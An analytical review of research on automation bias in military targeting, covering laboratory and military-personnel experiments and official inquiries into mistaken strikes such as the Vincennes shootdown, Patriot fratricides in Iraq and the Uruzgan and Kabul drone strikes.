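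A more accurate aid can still let fewer errors through, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches half, 10 get through. If a cruder program makes 200 and a more alert reviewer catches 80 per cent, 40 get through. But an army that improves its software should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than it measured with the old version.

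Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes made under an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias at all. Someone with ten seconds for a two-minute check cannot complete it, however well they understand the software's weaknesses.

### Tests of remedies

Skitka tested several remedies together on 144 students, who used the same kind of simulator alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. Some also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

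Only the explanation of the errors significantly reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training and 3.3 after an order to verify. No condition significantly reduced omission errors. The word "Verify" had no measurable effect, perhaps because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions.

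More surprisingly, pairs did not do significantly better than individuals at catching the unannounced events. Participants missed 31 per cent of these events on average, so if two people missed them independently, both would miss only about one in ten. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so this was not a test of a reviewer whose only job is to find mistakes. In a related simulator study, automation bias persisted in two-person crews of real pilots. Adding a signature to a target folder may do little to catch errors if each signatory has other work and expects someone else to have looked.

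Evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make airline pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, in which case an order to take responsibility would not have the same result.

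Telling users an aid's reliability has more promise. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. It sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told half of the 24 participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their reliance on the device more appropriately. An army can give users this information only if it has measured its software's reliability in conditions like the operation's.

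In Dzindolet's 2003 follow-up, students who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and used it more, even when their trust was unwarranted. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti considered it more promising to get users actively engaged in the decision.

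One way to reduce excessive trust is to put a small obstacle between the user and the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such obstacles worked, and suggest making users deliberate before they see the advice or showing it only when they ask. Their own results give some reason for caution, since participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which present reasons to doubt the machine's recommendation. A defeater for the white van might be a note that the warehouse entry is three years old.

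No remedy is likely to work for every cause of over-reliance on automation. In a study of computer alerts in health care, Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms and that training, a popular remedy, does not address all of them.

### Students, games and missing consequences

Many of the participants were students working for course credit. Those in the drone experiments had no training in identifying targets, and Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The sensor-to-shooter study had only 18 participants, and the combat identification study had only 24. Military training may matter, since cadets at the US military academy at West Point relied on advice more appropriately than comparable civilians did in a survey experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin.

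A student's mistake in a laboratory study doesn't kill anyone. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, or might make them stick with the machine's answer for fear of being blamed for overriding it. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger. Real operators may not fully feel the consequences either. Cummings argues that a computer display can act as a "moral buffer" between them and the people they attack.

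Error rates also differ. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the robot in the drone study was no better than chance. A targeting system might err much less often, which could make its users less watchful. It might also err much more often if it searches a population with few fighters. To learn how many errors its own staff catch, an army would have to test them on its own software, with known errors planted among the recommendations.

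The flight simulator experiments also gave students a gauge that was always right, so a student who followed a false instruction had plainly made a mistake. A targeting officer has no source that is always right, so missing the software's mistake does not prove that the officer failed to check.

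## Experiments on military personnel and trainee officers

Since 2023, a few research groups have run experiments on cadets, serving soldiers and senior officers. Most report that participants resisted or ignored a machine's advice. These findings are hard to reconcile with the laboratory results, and even harder to reconcile with wartime accounts of approvals given in seconds. Differences in what each experiment measured explain some of the disagreement.

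### A civilian baseline

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and were told after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more pictures, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

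In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters told participants that some teammates had undergone extensive testing and training and that others were still being tested. But they decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the teammates described as tested were no more likely to be right than the others.

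Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, slightly more often when the picture was hard and less often if they had done well in practice. The human analyst had more influence than the AI when the advisers had been extensively tested, but less when their training was unfinished, perhaps because people think that even a half-trained algorithm is better than a half-trained person.

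The curve in the title relates this influence to what people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from a short quiz, their exposure to the subject and their experience with programming and AI products. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. As they predicted, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

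The study counts participants as switchers whether the AI's advice led them to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one, so the curve shows who is easiest to influence, which is not the same as automation bias. Participants also had little reason to prefer their own judgment, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance. The fall at the top of the curve depends on few people, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

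### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

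| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the participant switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

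The two pairs of error rates differ because they have different denominators. The lower pair divides the errors by all trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and could not have caused this error. The higher pair covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The higher pair is the better measure of how often wrong advice leads to an error. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates do not overlap.

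Even the higher pair of figures understates the problem in one respect. If a participant has already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI makes the same mistake, the participant has no right answer to abandon. The practice scores indicate roughly how often each group was right initially. They suggest that cadets abandoned a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about one time in three. These are only estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

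The gap between the groups is therefore real and probably wider than the paper reports, but its cause is less clear. The civilians were close to guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking someone else's guess. The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could tell the aircraft apart, whatever they thought of AI. Practice scores made no significant difference in the adjusted figures, but skill affects this measure in two opposite ways. A skilled participant has more correct answers to abandon, but is less likely to abandon any one of them. If these effects cancel out, practice scores will seem not to matter even if skill is the reason people resist bad advice.

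A more serious fault is that the 44 and 45 per cent figures for algorithm aversion almost certainly include people who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues rely on these figures to conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The paper describes keeping only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals do not fit this description. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice before any were excluded. The paper reports 516. For civilians, the expected number is 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have agreed with the participant about half the time, and excluding those trials would have roughly halved both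 totals.

The aversion count leads to the same conclusion. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 had been real disagreements, the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of the 258 trials, even though they had the easier pictures and had scored 77 per cent in practice.

The likely explanation is that the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and left it unchanged would then count as having rejected correct advice. Suppose a cadet identifies 80 per cent of aircraft correctly and judges every piece of advice perfectly. In 100 trials the AI is right 50 times, and in 40 of those the cadet already agrees. This scoring would give the cadet an aversion rate of 40 per cent, although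 the cadet never rejected good advice. A reported rate of 44 per cent is therefore weak evidence of aversion. The counts of automation bias do not have this fault, because participants can switch to a wrong answer only if they first disagreed with it.

### What made cadets listen, and whether training helps

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser the experimenters described as extensively tested as for one described as still in development (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust.

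Following a system more because it is described as thoroughly tested is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment it was false, and a cadet could hardly have discovered this in ten rounds. The result therefore also shows that a claim of thorough testing makes future officers follow a system more, whether or not the claim is true. An army that issues software with an inflated accuracy figure should expect its better-educated officers to rely on the software as if the figure were correct.

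The experiment did not test training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents it as good news about training. Nobody assigned some cadets to a course on AI and others to none, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. More of the cadets were men (72 against 43 per cent), and more had studied science or engineering. The civilians did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar to millions of people in between. The course director invited cadets to complete the survey for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half did.

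Some of the paper's evidence also counts against the training explanation. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians did, but a participant's AI background did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Attitudes toward AI did not significantly predict this either, although on balance cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans and civilians agreed. Military education might have an effect in some other way, such as through practice in deciding under pressure, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. An army could easily test whether the training has an effect by giving it to half of a class first and testing everyone before the other half receives it.

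### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these studies is also the closest to real targeting. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, with Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, reported it in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers asked whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI because it seems objective and efficient, or less because they worry about its limits and about who answers for its mistakes (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

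According to the summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest for strikes that would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption that soldiers approve a machine's advice without scrutiny so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

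The result is evidence against one version of that assumption, that soldiers approve strikes because a computer proposed them. If they did, naming the computer as the source should have raised approvals, but among these participants it lowered them.

But an approval rate cannot show whether reviewers catch wrong advice, and comparing two such rates does not solve the problem. Suppose that soldiers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 would hit the wrong people. They approve 70 when they believe that a human analyst proposed them and 60 when they believe that software did. These figures are invented, and the lower rate could come about in very different ways:

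| | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Wrong strikes approved (of 20) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source named as a human analyst | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Source named as software, if soldiers catch its errors | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Source named as software, if soldiers only reject sound strikes | 50 | 10 | 60% |

In the bottom row, the soldiers distrust the software but still approve half of its wrong strikes. A person can be averse to a source and still fail to notice its errors. A reviewer who doesn't look at the other evidence will approve bad strikes from both human analysts and software. This raises both approval rates together, so the problem doesn't show up in the difference between them.

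To detect the failure, researchers would have to include proposed strikes where the visible evidence contradicts the target's description, such as a "rocket transporter" that the video shows carrying bread trays, and count how many participants approve them. To establish algorithm aversion, they would also need to know how reliable the software's advice was. If an army's software is less reliable than its analysts, soldiers who approve fewer of the software's strikes than the analysts' have judged correctly.

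According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The reported effect is that soldiers became as willing to approve the machine's strikes as a human's. That is an improvement if the strikes are sound. If they are not, the explanation has removed a useful reluctance, a risk that Romeo and Conti's review also points to. A reader's comment under Schneier's post says that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. A careful reviewer would want to see the sources, but all three pieces could derive from one old database entry.

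The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, soldiers' decisions differ partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence on the screen, and better explanations are unlikely to change that. Another reader wonders whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Approving a strike with many civilian deaths looks bad in a survey, and refusing it has no consequences for the participant. Still, a general wish to look humane would lower approvals for both sources. It would explain the difference between them only if participants thought trusting a machine looked worse than trusting a colleague.

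### Australian trainees and misleading labels

An Australian experiment did vary whether the machine was right. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner covering colleagues from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. A stranger appeared near the colleagues, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The trainee could click on the stranger to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

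Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software draws on video, for instance marking a person as armed or unarmed. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others, and a third group of clips had none. The researchers checked whether the trainee made the decision that the rules and the law of war required. Other details, notably what the stranger was holding, affected whether trainees did so, but neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect.

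This is neither automation bias nor the benefit that armies hope for. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They add that the trainees had been warned that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard every label. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students received a similar one and still followed most of the wrong instructions. But those students had to turn away from another task to check, whereas the trainees were already looking at the person the label described. An officer whose software reports a phone record or an informant's tip, however, cannot confirm it by watching the video.

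The sample was too small to rule out important effects. The trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four separate analyses by clip series and picture quality. If the estimates for one series come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that only about 29 per cent of trainees held fire when the stranger came out of a cabin with a camera, even in the clearer footage. Correct labels might have raised that figure to about 38 per cent, or lowered it to about 22, without producing a statistically significant result. The higher figure would mean nine fewer shootings in every hundred such encounters.

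In the other series, by the same reading, trainees made the correct decision about 95 per cent of the time in a typical clip, so there were almost no errors for correct labels to prevent. Incorrect labels could still have caused mistakes. The lack of a clear effect is mildly reassuring, but it comes from scenes in which most people could see for themselves what the stranger was holding.

The cabin clips are the more troubling part of the study, because the trainees' own perception was often wrong and they seem not to have used accurate labels. The published analysis can't settle whether they did, because it estimates one average effect of labels across rifles and cameras. If labels saved some photographers but didn't change decisions about riflemen, whom trainees nearly always shot anyway, the average would understate the labels' effect on decisions about photographers. A larger study could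 measure the two effects separately.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied more senior officers, though by asking them about AI rather than watching them use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment from October 2023 on officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which the researcher randomly varies several features of a product and infers from the answers how much each one matters. This avoids asking people directly what they care about, since they tend to list everything. In *Trust but verify*, published by Brookings, Lushenko describes varying nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology in this way.

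The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise and left some control to humans. International oversight also raised their trust. The officers weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko cites a study in which senior British officers applied largely similar criteria, and concludes that the results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines.

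These results show that senior officers have criteria, but not whether they apply them to a particular recommendation. Stated trust poorly predicted what Skitka's students did, and the West Point participants' attitudes did not predict their errors. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That definition suits someone choosing whether to adopt a system, but someone else has already made that choice for an officer reviewing the 60th target of the day.

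The preference for human control also creates a circular problem. If officers trust a system because someone checks its output, and the checker relaxes because others trust the system, the safeguard weakens as trust grows. Lushenko suggests that people may also sometimes trust AI because they see others using it. Leaders set the norms of a military unit, so subordinates may adopt a system to fit in, whatever they privately think of it. An anonymous survey at a war college would record those private opinions, so it could miss this effect.

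### Ten decisions and a full shift

Participants in these experiments had to decide quickly, but they made few decisions. The aircraft task allowed ten seconds or less for the first identification, and the Australian clips lasted about as long as the 20 seconds that some reports give for approving a target in Gaza. Each cadet made ten decisions, and each trainee made twelve. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale that AI could bring by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day.

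The number of decisions in an experiment matters partly because it limits how rare the machine's errors can be. The AI in the aircraft task gave wrong advice about half the time because researchers needed plenty of errors to count in only ten rounds. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, at least half of the participants would never see an error. A real reviewer of fairly accurate software spends most of the day approving correct recommendations, and laboratory subjects stop checking under those conditions. Fatigue could also make an officer approve everything, or become irritable and refuse more, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show which.

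Participants in these experiments also did not have to meet a quota. The American military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, or about 42 an hour, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). Staff may have reviewed many of those targets well beforehand, so this is not a rate of approval, but somebody had to supply the list. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), the AI specialist Noah Sylvia describes commanders as "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

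When a superior wants targets, the consequences of doubting a recommendation change. An Israeli participant who refused a strike in the replica system did not have to explain the decision to a commander, and the West Point cadets answered to a course director who was offering a tenth of a per cent of their grade. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation rather than to operator bias, and they suggest testing such cases with teams in a laboratory. A useful test would last a full shift, include mostly correct recommendations, and have someone of higher rank ask every hour how many targets were ready.

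## Official investigations of mistaken attacks, 1988 to 2021

Rank, exhaustion and enemy fire are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Official inquiries into mistaken attacks examine decisions made under all these pressures, and investigators can question the crews and obtain recordings that outsiders rarely see. Four American cases are documented well enough to compare what the sensors showed with what people believed.

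### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, which had about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and its findings, with comments by his superiors, are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

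The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with missile control and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its data on magnetic tape, which analysts later compared with the crew's recollections. The tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, staying inside its assigned air corridor and sending only a Mode III code from its identification transponder. Mode III is the civilian mode, although military aircraft can use it too, and Mode II is the military mode.

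The crew's first mistake concerned these codes. A sailor responsible for identification selected the aircraft on a device that reads transponders, but left it reading signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew away. The device picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's explanation is that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labeled the aircraft's radar track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, although the identification was a guess.

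About three minutes before the ship fired, an officer who had noticed the aircraft slowly rising jumped up and told Captain Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, and nobody pursued the idea. The plan had been to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.

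Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began to report over the internal circuit that it was descending, and ended up shouting. The readout on the petty officer's own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him, and told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens could not display altitude, and Rogers was using them to follow the gunboats. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

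Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. Rogers had also moved the best air-defence officer to the seat beside the captain's, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that would normally have verified such reports.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Several of the crew also misremembered the aircraft's altitude when the ship fired as around 7,800 feet, when it was nearly 13,000 feet. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The false version soon reached the public. Crowe at first announced that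 the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of emissions, previous flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of the crew took it for a scheduled airliner. The captain's decision was easier because nobody was shooting at the Sides and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

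The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. Their paper on West Point cadets says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But as Crowe pointed out, nobody had advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. It supplied a height, a speed and a transponder code, all consistent with a climbing airliner, and people had to identify the aircraft. The crew acted against correct data, mostly by not reading it, and they strongly trusted another machine reading, the stray military code.

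It is uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the ship's only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought altitude alone would probably not have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one was not answering warnings.

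### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews made the opposite mistake and trusted incorrect information from a machine. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot air-defence missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

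The Patriot's software classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered a transponder query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

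The Patriot crew had little information with which to question the symbol. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, unknown to its crew, and did not reply to the battery's coded query. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the traffic around them. Waiting might have helped, because the British board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms.

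The Register (2004) reported that a second Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had mistaken his jet for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, taking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". This would suit an army under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, so the base rate of enemy missiles was tiny. Although the batteries mistakenly shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 missions, 18 per cent of their targets were friendly if they engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft.

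The Board recommended giving operators more control but did not dismiss the case for speed. A crew that stops to question every symbol may let a real missile through. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles did any damage.

### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Aegis and the Patriot both have manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, a person can still halt an engagement. In their CSET case study, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of these modes on the Patriot with the Navy's on Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. Critics faulted the Army's training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. The Navy preferred human decisions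 and had several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that transponder equipment might be faulty.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the Patriot incidents, and a human in the loop approved the wrong target. The Patriot case is the clearest example of automation bias among the four, although much of the over-reliance was the Army's. The Army chose the criteria, the default mode and the training, and gave crews a minute to decide with almost no independent information. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but could not easily have discovered that the apparent missile was a Tornado aircraft.

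The comparison is suggestive, but a few disasters cannot show which service's approach is safer. The manual's advice on faulty transponders was to have other aircraft look at a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Even a Navy crew that distrusted the equipment could have shot down the silent Tornado by following this advice.

### A convoy in Uruzgan

Military crews had much more time to identify a target in Afghanistan on 21 February 2010. Before dawn, American special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, while three vehicles drove along a road a few miles away. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida and the crew of an AC-130 gunship tried for more than four hours to work out whether the people in the vehicles were friends or enemies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts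 of U.S. drone attack* (2011). Helicopters then attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12.

Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers on their way to buy stock, and families travelling to see doctors or relatives.

The Americans had some reason to be suspicious, because intercepted communications described insurgents gathering to attack the troops in the village, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Once the drone crew connected the convoy with those messages, they counted ordinary behaviour as further evidence. The passengers got out at dawn and prayed, as most Afghan travellers might have done. The blog Moon of Alabama's *Military Intelligence Is An Oxymoron*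 (2011) reproduces the camera operator's reaction from the newspaper's reconstruction: "Praying? I mean, seriously, that's what they do."

Later the convoy turned away from the American troops. According to an account that the blog Dead Wild Roses reposted in *Murder, by the numbers* (2015), the ground commander took this as confirmation that the enemy was manoeuvring. The turn looked like a flanking movement, and the earlier approach had looked like an attack, so it is hard to think of a route that would have cleared the passengers of suspicion.

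Observers spotted two children near the vehicles before the strike, but the Predator crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, concluded that the drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), McHale also faulted poorly functioning command posts, which should have analysed the evidence and told the commander that the vehicles were not a threat. The US Air Force, whose crew flew the drone, described the findings more broadly in its own statement, as problems of communication, experience and decision-making among forces on the ground and in the air.

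Little of the doubt reached the helicopter crews, who arrived late. In the account on Dead Wild Roses, they heard that observers had positively identified three weapons and 21 "MAMs", or military-aged males, and that the crews were clear to fire. Nobody mentioned adolescents or children. Over the radio, people had reduced hours of uncertain video to a count of weapons and men, just as software can discard the second most likely label before a result reaches the officer.

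After their first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped firing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. They had a different view of the convoy and had not spent the morning gathering evidence against it. Commanders took longer to change their minds, and did not report the civilian casualties for nearly 12 hours despite ample evidence of them.

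### An aid worker's car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 the US military was evacuating people from Kabul airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 Americans. A strike cell (a team that directs attacks from a distance) in Qatar followed a car through the city for eight hours and concluded it was part of a plot to bomb the airport. The driver was Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. A drone strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

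Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The US Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) concludes that those involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. This assessment was wrong, and rested mainly on how they interpreted intelligence and the movements they had watched.

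Said attributed this to confirmation bias, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. After the attack on the airport, the analysts expected another and were looking for the people who would carry it out. Stops at several addresses and passengers getting in and out would fit a bomber's day and an aid worker's equally well.

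The full report is classified, so the public cannot follow those eight hours minute by minute, as it can with the seven minutes on the Vincennes. Steven Kwon, the aid group's president, called the investigation "deeply disappointing and inadequate", according to The Washington Times (2021). He did not understand how there had been a mistake if no one had acted wrongly.

### Why more watching did not help

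| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the sensors picked up** | A steady climb and a civilian-mode code, plus a stray military code | A descending aircraft that did not answer a query | Three vehicles and their passengers, including children | A car and its occupants moving around the city |
| **What the software contributed** | Accurate height and speed, but no identification | A false classification as an attacking missile | Video, with no known AI recommendation | Video, with no known AI recommendation |
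| **What people believed** | A fighter was diving at the ship | A missile was about to hit the battery | Insurgents were manoeuvring to attack | A bomber was preparing to strike the airport |
| **Time available** | 7 minutes | About 1 minute | Over 4 hours | 8 hours |

Only the Patriot crews followed a machine's wrong advice. In the two drone cases, people misread video themselves, so removing AI from targeting would not eliminate this kind of error. The drone cases also suggest that giving reviewers more time would not be enough for them to catch mistakes.

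Extra time can make a wrong belief stronger. Suppose analysts start with a 10 per cent chance that a convoy is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9. They then make five observations, such as a stop for prayer, that are equally likely whether the passengers are fighters or civilians. The odds should stay at 1 to 9. But if the analysts treat each observation as twice as likely if the passengers are fighters, the odds double five times to 32 to 9, or a 78 per cent chance that the convoy is hostile.

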